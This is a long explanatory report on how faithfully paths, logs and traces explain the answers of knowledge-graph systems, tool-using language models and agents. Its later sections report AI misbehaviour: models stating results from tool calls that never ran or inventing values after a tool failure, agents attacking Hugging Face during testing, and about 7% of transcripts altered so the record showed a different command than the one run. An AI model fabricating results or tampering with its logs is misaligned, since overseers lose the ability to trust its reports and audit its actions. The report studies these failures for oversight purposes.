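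More recent systems use a language model for this, which also lets them take questions in ordinary English. Think-on-Graph (2024) starts from the entities named in the question. The model reads the links around them, follows the few that look most useful, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough to answer. In Reasoning on Graphs (2024), a model first proposes chains of relations that might lead to the answer. The program then retrieves matching paths from the graph, and the model reads these paths before answering.

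MINERVA and AnyBURL answer with the last node on the path, so the path determines the answer. In Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs, the path is only context for a language model, which can write an answer that is not on the path or one that it would have given without the path.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Lv and colleagues describe a trained agent that was asked how the actor Chuck Connors died. It correctly answered natural causes, but its path relied on where people had been born and had died. A path through Los Angeles will usually lead to the right answer, even though the city is no reason to think that somebody died naturally, because many people in the graph were born and died there and most deaths are from natural causes.

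The same thing could happen in Northfield:

```
Mara --lives on--> Canal Street <--lives on-- Ivo --receives--> rent allowance
```

If most households on Canal Street receive the allowance, this route gives the right answer for most of the street's residents, though it contains nothing about their incomes. The agent's reward depends only on where a walk ends, so training does not discourage the route.

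Such a path is a faithful record of the route the agent took to the node it gave as its answer. But it does not give a rationale or show why the network preferred each link to the alternatives, which depends on the network's weights.

To find out how common bad paths are, Lv and colleagues built a graph of about 176,000 triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and set aside a twentieth as test queries. They then collected every path of up to three links between the two ends of each test triple. This gave about 16 million paths, too many for people to rate, so they removed the entity names. That left 96,019 patterns, each a rule like the one about instruments.

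Annotators judged up to ten real paths for each of the 15,458 patterns that AnyBURL had mined with a confidence of at least 0.01. Ten people rated each path as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and each pattern received the average score of its paths. All other patterns received the same low score, based on ratings of a sample of them. Most of the published examples for the instrument rule scored 1. A rule that a film's cast includes its producer's spouse scored 0, although it correctly predicts that Julie Andrews appears in *Victor/Victoria*, which her husband Blake Edwards produced.

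Lv and colleagues then computed three measures for each method. Path recall (PR) is the share of test queries for which the method finds at least one path to the right answer. Local interpretability (LI) is the average score of the path it ranks highest, counting only those queries. Global interpretability combines the two:

```
GI = PR × LI
```

The best walking agent was a version of RuleGuider, which also rewards the agent for following rules that AnyBURL assigns high confidence. It found a path for 89.3% of queries, and these paths scored 34.3 out of 100 on average, so its GI is 0.893 × 34.3 = 30.6.

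| Method | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP (learned rules) | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| MINERVA (walking agent) | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| RuleGuider (walking agent) | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| AnyBURL (mined rules) | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Best path available in the graph | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

NeuralLP shows why LI alone would be misleading. Its paths were much better than any other model's, but it found one for only a tenth of the queries. AnyBURL had a higher GI than any walking agent, and its first answer was correct more often than theirs.

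Lv and colleagues had scored patterns instead of paths as a shortcut, so they also had people rate 300 sampled paths for each method directly. The GI scores changed by 1.8 points on average. AnyBURL's score fell to 35.9, RuleGuider's stayed almost level at 30.1, and MINERVA's rose to 25.3. Mined rules still scored highest, but their lead was smaller than in the table. The shortcut may have favoured AnyBURL slightly, because people had rated in detail only patterns that AnyBURL had mined.

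### Why even the best paths score low

The last row of the table shows the score from using the highest-rated path for every query, so no method could do better on this graph. Almost every pair of entities has a path between them, but the best path scores only 63.4 on average.

Part of the reason is that some facts do not follow from others. Lv and colleagues give the example of cause of death, which is difficult to infer by any reasonable path. One rule in their data infers a person's cause of death from their spouse's.

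The graph may also lack the facts needed for a good reason. In *SQUIRE*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2022) rated paths on FB15K237, an older test graph with many of the same entities but different relations. For more than 70% of its queries, they saw no reasonable path because relevant nodes and links were missing. Of MINERVA's paths to correct answers, they judged only 2.1% reasonable. When no reasonable path exists, a method that has to show a path will show a bad one. GI does not discourage this, because a missing path and an unreasonable one both count as 0.

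SQUIRE deals with gaps in the graph by generating a path instead of searching for one. A neural network of the kind used in language models produces the path one symbol at a time, and the path can include links that the graph doesn't contain. On FB15K237, 7.3% of its paths to correct answers were reasonable, a higher rate than MINERVA's but, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, still too low for practical use.

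SQUIRE's freedom to invent links helps most when the graph is sparse. Bai and colleagues also trained it on an existing cut-down version of the graph, which keeps only a fifth of the training triples, and its first answer was still correct for 18.3% of queries. But it reached the correct answer by a path wholly within the reduced graph for only 7.5% of queries, and by a path wholly within the original graph for 13.8%. About a quarter of its paths to correct answers contained a link that was in neither graph. Some of these links may be true facts that the graph lacks, but a reader cannot look them up. Such a path is written in the notation of a graph, but it is closer to a language model's written reasoning than to the record of a search, because one network produces both the steps and the answer.

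SQUIRE can also rank each candidate by the sum of the probabilities of all the paths leading to it, which improves its answers slightly. The most likely path then accounts for only part of the ranking, much as one rule accounted for only part of MYCIN's certainty about E. coli. AnyBURL, as Lv and colleagues used it, ranks an answer by its strongest rule, so a single path can be the main basis for the answer.

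### Corrupting every link in the graph

Many systems use a graph without following any single path to the answer. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studies such systems on multiple-choice questions. One neural network turns the question and a possible answer into a list of numbers. A second does the same for the part of the graph around the entities that the question and answer mention. A third combines the two lists into a score, and the system picks the answer with the highest score. The second network also assigns weights to paths in the graph, and developers offer the path with the most weight as the explanation.

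If a person answered questions by consulting facts, corrupting the facts would corrupt the answers. Raman and colleagues tested whether this also held for the systems. They trained each one with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and then stopped all further learning. Next they altered every link in the graph and asked the test questions again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a system called MHGRN, on two standard sets of questions:

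| Graph used for the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate system that reads only text) | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Original graph | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Relations swapped between links | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| Each relation replaced by the least plausible one | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| One end of each link moved to another entity | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| False relations chosen by a trained program | 67.7 | 55.5 |

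On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the graph seemed to add six points to accuracy. But no corruption of the graph lowered accuracy by more than one point, and deleting nearly all of it lowered accuracy by less than half a point. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4%. Most of the six-point gain therefore did not depend on the system using facts from the graph when it answered. Training with the graph may have improved the rest of the system, but Raman and colleagues do not establish the cause.

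On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all the simple corruptions reduced accuracy to about the level of the text-only system or below it, so the system did depend on what the graph contained. This may be because CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet.

The trained program in the last row preserved a little over half of the graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA. Raman and colleagues rewarded it for finding implausible relations that left the system's performance intact. Its success proves that such corruptions exist, but ordinary errors in a graph may still reduce performance.

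These figures are totals, which limits what we can learn from them about a particular explanation. A system could answer 68% of questions correctly with each of two graphs but get different questions right each time. To find out whether an answer depended on the path shown for it, a researcher would have to change that path and ask the same question again.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily, for a sample of 30 questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, usability (whether a path was relevant to the question and answer) averaged 0.08 for CommonsenseQA and 0.11 for OpenBookQA. With the corrupted graph, the averages were 0.12 and 0.10. The raters found the paths almost useless with either graph, though the system had used the same graphs to answer correctly.

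These ratings are weak evidence. The three raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated the top path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, for which a relevant path would be surprising. One example in the paper has a usability rating of 2.0, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. The perturbation results do not depend on these ratings and are much stronger evidence.

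### Recommendations that do not need the relation

Recommender systems can offer similar explanations. A service might tell a customer that it suggested a film because she liked another by the same director. Raman and colleagues ran their test on two systems that use a graph in this way, KGCN and RippleNet, using music data from Last.FM and film data from MovieLens. They trained both systems on only part of the data, to imitate a service that knows little about its customers.

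The measure was AUC, the chance that a system ranks an item the customer chose above one she did not. Random guessing scores 50%. On the film data, RippleNet scored 97.46% with the original graph and 97.45% when implausible relations replaced the real ones. A system without a graph scored 91.30%. The graph helped, but the meaning of its links made almost no difference, so an explanation that cited the director would name a relation that RippleNet could rank films almost equally well without.

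RippleNet did depend on which items the graph connected, and its score fell to 93.42 when Raman and colleagues moved the links. KGCN was less sensitive to this change, scoring 96.21 with random neighbours compared with 96.62 originally. Neither the relation nor the particular item at the other end of the link seems to have mattered much for KGCN.

Both systems blend information from neighbouring items and report how much weight each neighbour received, rather than following a path to the item they recommend. A recommender that worked like MINERVA would always depend on its path, because the recommended item would be where the path ended. But the path could still reach that item through an intermediate step like Los Angeles in the earlier example.

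### Language models that already know the answer

A language model can usually answer many factual questions from its training, without a graph. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1-mini questions from WebQSP, a standard test about facts in the Freebase knowledge graph. Without access to any graph, it had an F1 of 47.7, compared with 57.5 for Think-on-Graph using the same model. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. A correct answer shown beside a sensible path is therefore weak evidence that the model used the path.

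Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question asking for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for Best Actor. Their graph lists 97 winners. Think-on-Graph keeps only a few entities at each step, and if it keeps three, it cannot reach a director who worked only with the other 94. It also relies on the language model's memory for the directors' nationalities instead of looking them up, so it may wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British.

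The system could still display a path from the Oscar to an actor and from the actor to Hooper. Every link would be true, but none would concern nationality. Changing Hooper's nationality in the graph would not change the answer, because the system never used that fact.

Liu and colleagues propose a Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) to measure how much the answers come from the graph. An answer scores 1 if operations on the graph produced all of it. It scores 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the model completed the answer from its own knowledge. An answer that came only from the model's memory scores 0. KGR is the average score over all questions.

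On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder test, Think-on-Graph with GPT-4.1-mini had a KGR of 30.3%, and a similar system called Plan-on-Graph had 37.1%. Because of the half marks, a KGR of 30.3% could mean that the graph fully produced 30.3% of the answers and memory produced the rest, or that the graph contributed candidates to 60.6% of the answers and fully produced none. So between about 39% and 70% of the answers came from memory alone.

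KGR depends on which stage of the program produced the answer, so it does not test whether changing the graph would change the answer. A model given a list of candidates could answer without using the list and still get half a mark.

Liu and colleagues also define Faithful-F1, which is KGR multiplied by F1. This product can mislead because it combines two averages that may come from different questions. Suppose a system takes half its answers from the graph, all of them wrong, and the other half from memory, all of them right. Its KGR and F1 would each be about 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 would be about 0.25, although no answer would be both correct and grounded in the graph. GI avoids this problem because LI counts only the queries for which the method found a path.

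Models also make mistakes with facts they have been given. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.65% of the responses it examined from three systems, Think-on-Graph, Readi and StructGPT, contained a statement that conflicted with the retrieved triples or with known facts.

One question was which business conference the company PLS Inc sponsors. The triples listed MarketMakers as a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event the company sponsors, and explained that it sounded like a business-focused event. A reader who saw only the link between PLS Inc and Dealmakers Expo would have seen a true fact offered in support of a wrong answer.

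### Removing one fact at a time

A perturbation test can look for the facts that affected a particular answer. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply such a test to GraphRAG, a family of systems that retrieve part of a knowledge graph and give it to a language model as context. The system first answers the question with everything it has retrieved. XGRAG then removes one node or one link, asks again, and measures how far the meaning of the new answer has moved from that of the original:

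```
importance = 1 − similarity(original answer, new answer)
```

It repeats this for each node or link, then divides all the scores by the largest one. The scores rank the retrieved facts by their apparent effect on the answer. They are better evidence of what the model relied on than a displayed path is, because the model had to answer without each fact in turn.

Dividing by the largest score hides how much the graph mattered overall. Suppose that removing each of three nodes changes the answer by 0.80, 0.40 and 0, which gives scaled scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Changes of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would give the same scaled scores, even though the graph hardly affected the answer. Changes that small might only reflect different wording from one run to the next. A user who sees only the scaled scores cannot tell these cases apart, so the system should show the unscaled scores too.

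It is harder to check whether the ranking is right. Li and colleagues count a node or link as relevant if its text is similar enough to the model's answer, so a node for clothes is relevant to the answer "They set off to wash clothes". By this standard, XGRAG had an F1 of 0.62 when it removed nodes, compared with 0.54 for an older method that removes words from retrieved text.

But a node can resemble the answer without causing it. If the model answered from memory, a matching node would still count as relevant. A fact in the middle of a chain may also be essential but look nothing like the answer, as with the actor who connects the Oscar to a director. The F1 of 0.62 therefore measures how well the ranking agrees with a list of items that resemble the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce biases, and suggest using human ratings in future. Their tests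 also used small models and mostly stories, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models or about graphs in medicine or finance.

Removing facts one at a time can also make important facts seem unimportant when the graph contains the same information twice. If "Watch" and "Gold Watch" are separate nodes for one object, the model can probably still answer after losing either, so both will seem unimportant. XGRAG merges such duplicates first, which raised its F1 from 0.41 to 0.71 on the story of Goldilocks. Merging does not help when two different facts each support the answer, as when Mara qualifies both as a pensioner and because of her income. Finding such cases would mean removing facts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Even removing items one at a time takes an extra run of the language model for each item.

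*Ex-GraphRAG* (Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated runs for one part of the system. Some GraphRAG systems give the language model the retrieved facts both as text and as a list of numbers from a neural network called an encoder. Ordinary encoders mix information from neighbouring nodes so thoroughly that nobody can separate the nodes' contributions. *Ex-GraphRAG* uses an encoder that builds its output from a sum with a separate term for each node, so each node's exact contribution is available immediately. But these are contributions only to the encoder's output, and the language model may still ignore that output or rely on the text.

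Sade and colleagues then kept only the 25 nodes with the largest contributions in the text. On a set of biomedical questions, using a search that followed chains of several links, the share of correct first answers fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute this to the loss of nodes such as drug classes and protein families, which contribute little themselves but connect the others. Because the comparison removed everything outside the top 25, the loss of other context may also have contributed to the drop. The result is still a good reason not to treat a short list of high-scoring nodes as the whole basis of an answer.

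Sade and colleagues' more auditable encoder was less accurate in this setting than the best ordinary encoder, getting 29.3% of first answers right compared with 34.1%. With a simpler search, the difference was only about one percentage point.

### When a query computes the answer

Systems with language models can also let the graph determine the answer. Liu and colleagues propose CCoR, in which the language model chooses a chain of relations and a database runs the chain as a query. A second chain can then check any condition in the question.

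One of their test questions is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The first chain leads from Robinson to eight teams. The second looks up their fight songs and leaves only Washington Huskies football, which is correct. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph each called the language model at least 30 times, then relied on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington".

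In CCoR's trace, the link between the team and its song helped produce the answer. Without that link in the graph, the query would not return the team. But the query does not show why the language model chose these relations. If the model had chosen an unsuitable relation, the database would have followed it just as exactly.

CCoR also falls back on the model's memory when it cannot construct a chain. Its KGR on ComplexWebQuestions was 69.1% with GPT-4.1-mini, more than twice that of Think-on-Graph, but the graph still did not fully determine a substantial share of answers. On questions with explicit conditions, switching to the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised CCoR's KGR from 61.9% to 77.3%, so a more capable model does not necessarily rely more on its memory, at least when the system has it build a query. CCoR records each fallback, so a developer could tell users which answers came from the graph.

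Even when a query fully determines the answer, the explanation shown to the user may omit a fact the query used. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses shares and reports that a company has outperformed if its return exceeds both its sector's and the market's over the same period. An explanation that gave only the company's own return would be true, but it would not be enough to check the conclusion.

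Nasir and colleagues therefore test each condition against the whole graph, the facts the system lists as support, and the explanation it delivers. In a replay of 21 earlier findings, two lacked the trading-volume figures their conclusions required. All 21 passed after a repair. There are few cases, and the share data are for demonstration only, but the test catches an error that checking the answer alone would miss.

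The method also distinguishes a condition that fails from one that nobody can assess. Nasir and colleagues applied it to official figures on hospital waiting times in England. Of 532 healthcare providers with data, 91 met the 92% threshold and 441 did not. The system recorded one more provider as unavailable instead of treating its missing figures as zero. The method does not guarantee that the stored figures are right. Nasir and colleagues found scaling errors when they went back to the sources of their financial data.

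## Logs of program execution

In CCoR, a database runs a query and the answer follows from the query and the stored facts. A general program can also repeat steps, keep running totals, choose between branches and call other programs. Its execution log can record each call with its arguments and return value, the value of every variable after every line, and the branch taken at each choice. Recording everything is slow and takes a lot of space, so most working software logs only the events that its developers chose or that a law requires.

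### Ten lines and eighteen entries

Suppose Northfield pays the allowance for each month in which a resident earned less than €1,500. Mara claims for January, February and March, when she earned €1,200, €1,600 and €1,300. This program counts the months the town owes her, and also saves her average income for the town's statistics:

```
1   read incomes, limit
2   months = 0
3   total = 0
4   for each income in incomes:
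5       total = total + income
6       if income < limit:
7           months = months + 1
8   average = total / number of incomes
9   save average
10  return months
```

A full log has one entry each time a line runs:

```
1   incomes = 1200, 1600, 1300; limit = 1500   *
2   months = 0                                 *
3   total = 0
4   income = 1200                              *
5   total = 1200
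6   1200 < 1500 -> true                        *
7   months = 1                                 *
4   income = 1600                              *
5   total = 2800
6   1600 < 1500 -> false
4   income = 1300                              *
5   total = 4100
6   1300 < 1500 -> true                        *
7   months = 2                                 *
4   no more incomes
8   average = 1366.67
9   saved 1366.67
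10  return 2                                   *
```

The loop makes the log longer than the program. Each month adds three entries, or four if Mara earned less than the limit, and the rest of the program adds seven. For n months, of which k qualify:

```
entries = 7 + 3n + k
```

A year with nine qualifying months produces 52 log entries. For 10,000 such claimants, the log would have 520,000 entries, although the program would still have ten lines.

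A dynamic slice shortens the log of a run by keeping only the steps that contributed to a chosen value. The slicing tool starts at the output and works backwards. Line 10 returned the value of "months", which line 7 had set to 2 in March. Line 7 used the earlier value of 1, and it ran only because the test on line 6 was true. That test used the limit and the March income. The tool follows these links back to the inputs, which leaves the ten entries marked with a star. February's entry for line 4 stays because the program had to pass February to reach March. The slice omits the entries related to the average because the number of months does not depend on it.

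The slice also drops the February test because line 7 didn't run that month, so nothing from February was added to the count. But if Mara had earned €1,400 in February, the program would have returned 3. The slice therefore lacks the one entry that would show her why the town isn't paying her for February. Support graphs have a similar gap when a conclusion depends on the absence of a fact. A variant of slicing, called relevant slicing, also keeps tests that could have changed the output if their results had been different.

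Even a slice can be long. If Mara claims for a year with nine qualifying months, including December, her slice has 33 of the 52 entries, because all nine months contributed to the count.

### What a complete log omits

Mara's average income was €1,367, so a rule based on averages would have given her all three months. The log contains both the average and the limit, but not the reason the program compares the limit with each month's income rather than with the average. The town may have chosen this rule, or the programmer may have misread the regulation. The log also doesn't explain constants such as the €1,500 limit, so a reader cannot tell whether it is before or after tax, or which year it applies to.

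Like Mara's earlier log, this one contains only the steps that ran, so errors elsewhere in the program may not show up in it. If a claimant has no recorded incomes, the loop never runs, line 8 divides by zero, and the program crashes. A careful reader of the program would find this error, but nobody could find it from Mara's log or from her slice, which leaves out line 8.

### When a language model reads the result

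The town's program returns its own answer, but in many newer systems a language model decides which code to run and then writes the answer itself. Developers call such a system an agent if the model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a Python interpreter or a web search, and reading what they return. The model might not use these results in its answer, just as it might not use the paths that Think-on-Graph retrieves.

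The code may also cover only part of the work. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes how models use an interpreter for mathematics. A model sometimes uses code to test a conjecture or do a tedious calculation. In the most common pattern, it reasons its way to an equation and then uses code to solve it. The log therefore begins after much of the difficult reasoning and does not show whether the equation is right.

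*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model ignoring a correct result from its own code. The problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's reasoning gave 18 and its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the audited model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the final answer followed the reasoning instead of the output. In a further analysis of four models on four sets of problems, at least 15% of errors in every combination were cases where the model overrode a correct tool output. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models ignore tool results overall.

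Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the code, the system takes the probability p of the model's most likely choice, and then calculates the geometric mean:

```
confidence = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n)
```

The system tells the model to trust the result if the score is above a threshold and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for models with up to 32 billion weights. It probably makes the answer depend on the run more often, too. But a model can be confident in code that answers the wrong question.

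### How often models ignore a result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this more directly with 750 questions that each required a tool. Each question had a built-in perturbation test, in which the tool returned an invented value chosen to differ from the one the model had probably memorised. An answer containing the invented value is strong evidence that the model used the tool, because the model was unlikely to guess that value.

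Of the 19 models, 17 called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. The other two were older models, Llama-3.1-70B at 11.2% and Llama-3.1-8B at 30.4%. Llama-3.1-8B failed to make a valid call in another 20.6% of tasks, so it ignored the result in about 38% of the tasks where it had one. Most models failed to call the tool much more often than they ignored its result, with failure rates of 12% to 29% across all 19 models. Soni used single questions that the model could answer by repeating the returned value, so the rates could be quite different in long tasks where a model has to combine many results.

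The log's contents affect the model's output even less when the model writes the log itself. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to work through short Python functions, writing down the variables at each step and then the output. They then changed a value in this trace, either to correct an error or to introduce one, and asked for the output again. The output of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time.

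The model could still see the function and its input, so it may have worked out the answer from those rather than from the trace. That would be sensible if the edit had introduced an error. Somov and colleagues report that the gap between the original and edited traces largely disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the model's intermediate steps.

### Calls that never ran, and code that only prints

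Sometimes a model reports the result of a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on which of 13 models the agent used. Usually the model had written a call and a final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer without running the call. Somebody reading the model's text would see, for example, a request to a weather tool followed by a temperature, but the software's log would show that no tool had returned one.

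These rates depend on the software as well as the models. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-calling format.

A program that only prints an answer is harder to spot because it does run. If a model has already decided that the answer is 17 and executes `print(17)`, the log correctly records that the program ran and printed 17. A dynamic slice would show that the output depends only on a number typed into the code, not on anything in the question. It would also expose a program that does a long calculation and then prints a typed-in number. It would help less with `print(8 + 9)`, where a reader has to work out where the 8 and the 9 came from. Researchers do not appear to have measured how often models write code like this.

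### Answers that depend on a bad result

An answer can also depend on a tool too much. Gurram let a model write its first tool call, changed one argument before the call ran, and compared the model's answer with its answer to the same task without the change. In one case, the model asked about London but the tool received Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where at least one call ran and no call failed its format check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

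The answers depended heavily on what the tools returned, and agents seldom both noticed a wrong result and repeated the call correctly. The log contained the evidence they missed, because the question was about one city and the executed call was for another. The tools were simulated, and most of the models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better.

In the same experiment, the measured rise in errors depended heavily on the scoring method. The figures above come from a program that checked each answer against the correct tool results. When three language models graded the same answers, the error rate rose by only 2.5 points. The models compared the answers with stored reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't give the right answer.

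Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models do when a tool returns nothing usable. When the result had the status "error", no model responded dishonestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing, out of date or corrupted, up to 45.3% of responses either stated a value that the result could not support or declined for an invented reason. In those cases, the log contains a call that looks successful, followed by an answer that isn't based on the call's result.

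Gurram tried to catch this with GPT-4o-mini by blocking answers with numbers that appeared in no tool result, but the check clearly flagged many harmless numbers. It blocked 62 answers, and only 24% of those tasks had gone wrong in a comparison run without the check, compared with 56% of all tasks. These percentages are rough because the scoring used crude text matching. The check flagged harmless numbers partly because it also counted list numbering and parts of dates.

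*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer can come from several failures. The agent may have accepted the first bad result, checked it against more bad evidence, or obtained the correct figure and then drawn the wrong conclusion. Extra tool calls don't prove that the agent checked anything, because it may have repeated the same calculation. To tell these failures apart, someone has to work out from the log what evidence the agent had at each point.

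### Finding the errors in a long log

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this work. They collected 148 logs from agents that were either answering research questions or fixing software bugs. The logs use OpenTelemetry, a standard format that divides a run into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and records its inputs and outputs. Spans can be nested, so a reader can see which larger operation each step belonged to.

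Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per log. Each log took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate. In one error, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the text of the task.

A model taking the test receives a whole log and has to find each error and assign it to a category. The table gives percentages for five of the eight models:

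| Model | Research: location | Research: location and category | Bug fixing: location | Bug fixing: location and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| o3 | 53.5 | 9.2 | log too long | log too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4 | 4.7 | log too long | log too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The length of the logs was part of the problem, and scores tended to be lower on longer ones. The research logs averaged about 287,000 tokens and the bug-fixing logs 617,000, counted with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, and the longest log reached 7.5 million. The test was also harder because it had more than twenty error categories, and a model that found an error but gave it the wrong label got no credit in the combined score. The location score is therefore a better guide to whether a model could help a developer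 find errors. The best model located about half of the errors in the research logs and a quarter of those in the bug-fixing logs.

### Finding the step to blame

A developer whose agent has failed may need to find only the error that caused the failure, not every error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding that error. It has 184 cases from 127 multi-agent systems, and the task is to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step.

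They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive when:

```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. But the definition assumes that the agents get the later steps right once somebody has corrected step t. Taken literally, this could make a harmless early slip the cause. If one agent misspells a street name at step 2 without consequence, and another misreads the income limit at step 9, correcting step 2 and everything after it produces a success. The annotators seem to have used more judgement, since they looked for the most serious mistakes.

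The three experts worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems, which made the task slow. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the same pages to check whether the information was there. They spent 84 hours in total, just under half an hour per case, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements. They settled these by discussion, so the official answers are partly a matter of opinion.

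Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, so a developer who knows which agent failed still has much of the log to read. On the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, the best method found the right step in only 8.8% of cases.

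The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are not a fair measure of current models. Researchers have since developed new methods, such as *ASCon* (2026), and several new benchmarks, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists. An actual investigation provides more recent evidence of how a newer model handles long logs.

### Thirteen hundred transcripts

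In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out from the records what the agents had done. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of the three researchers was on contract from another organisation, Redwood Research.

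The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not have read all this themselves in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

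Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the researchers, though they saw no specific case of this. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

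The records were also incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

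In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran, so these logs do not reliably show even what happened. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. METR could not rule out more skilful tampering that left no sign in the transcript, but thought it unlikely because it would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill and found none.

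## Where a neural network supplies the symbols or the program

Even an untampered log starts only once the system has symbols to work on. In many systems, a neural network supplies these symbols by reading raw input or by translating a request in ordinary language into a program, and the log does not show how it did so. If the network misreads 4,200 on Mara's payslip as 1,200, the decision will often be wrong, and somebody may notice. But a network can also get symbols wrong in ways that leave every decision correct.

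### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review research on systems that apply fixed rules to a network's output. They call the symbols in that output concepts. Each has a name, such as "red light", and a value, such as true or false. One of their examples is a simplified driving system with a single rule:

```
STOP if and only if (pedestrian OR red light)
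```

Developers usually train such a network on the final answers alone, using dashcam pictures marked "stop" or "go". They rarely mark which pictures contain pedestrians, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. Training therefore connects the symbol "red light" to actual red lights only through the decision to stop, and pedestrians call for the same decision. A network that outputs "red light" for every picture of a pedestrian will still give the correct stop-or-go answer every time.

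This is a reasoning shortcut: the network gives symbols unintended meanings, and the final answers still come out right. If somebody crosses the road while the light is green, the car stops and leaves this trace:

```
Stop                          (rule: pedestrian OR red light)
|-- Red light: true           (network, from the camera)
```

The picture contains no red light, but the inference is valid and the rule engine did rely on the red-light symbol. Switching that symbol to false would change the answer, so the trace would pass a perturbation test.

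Readers are unlikely to suspect this, because the symbol has a clear name. The author of the rule chooses that name, but training determines what the network uses it for, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer decides what a name refers to.

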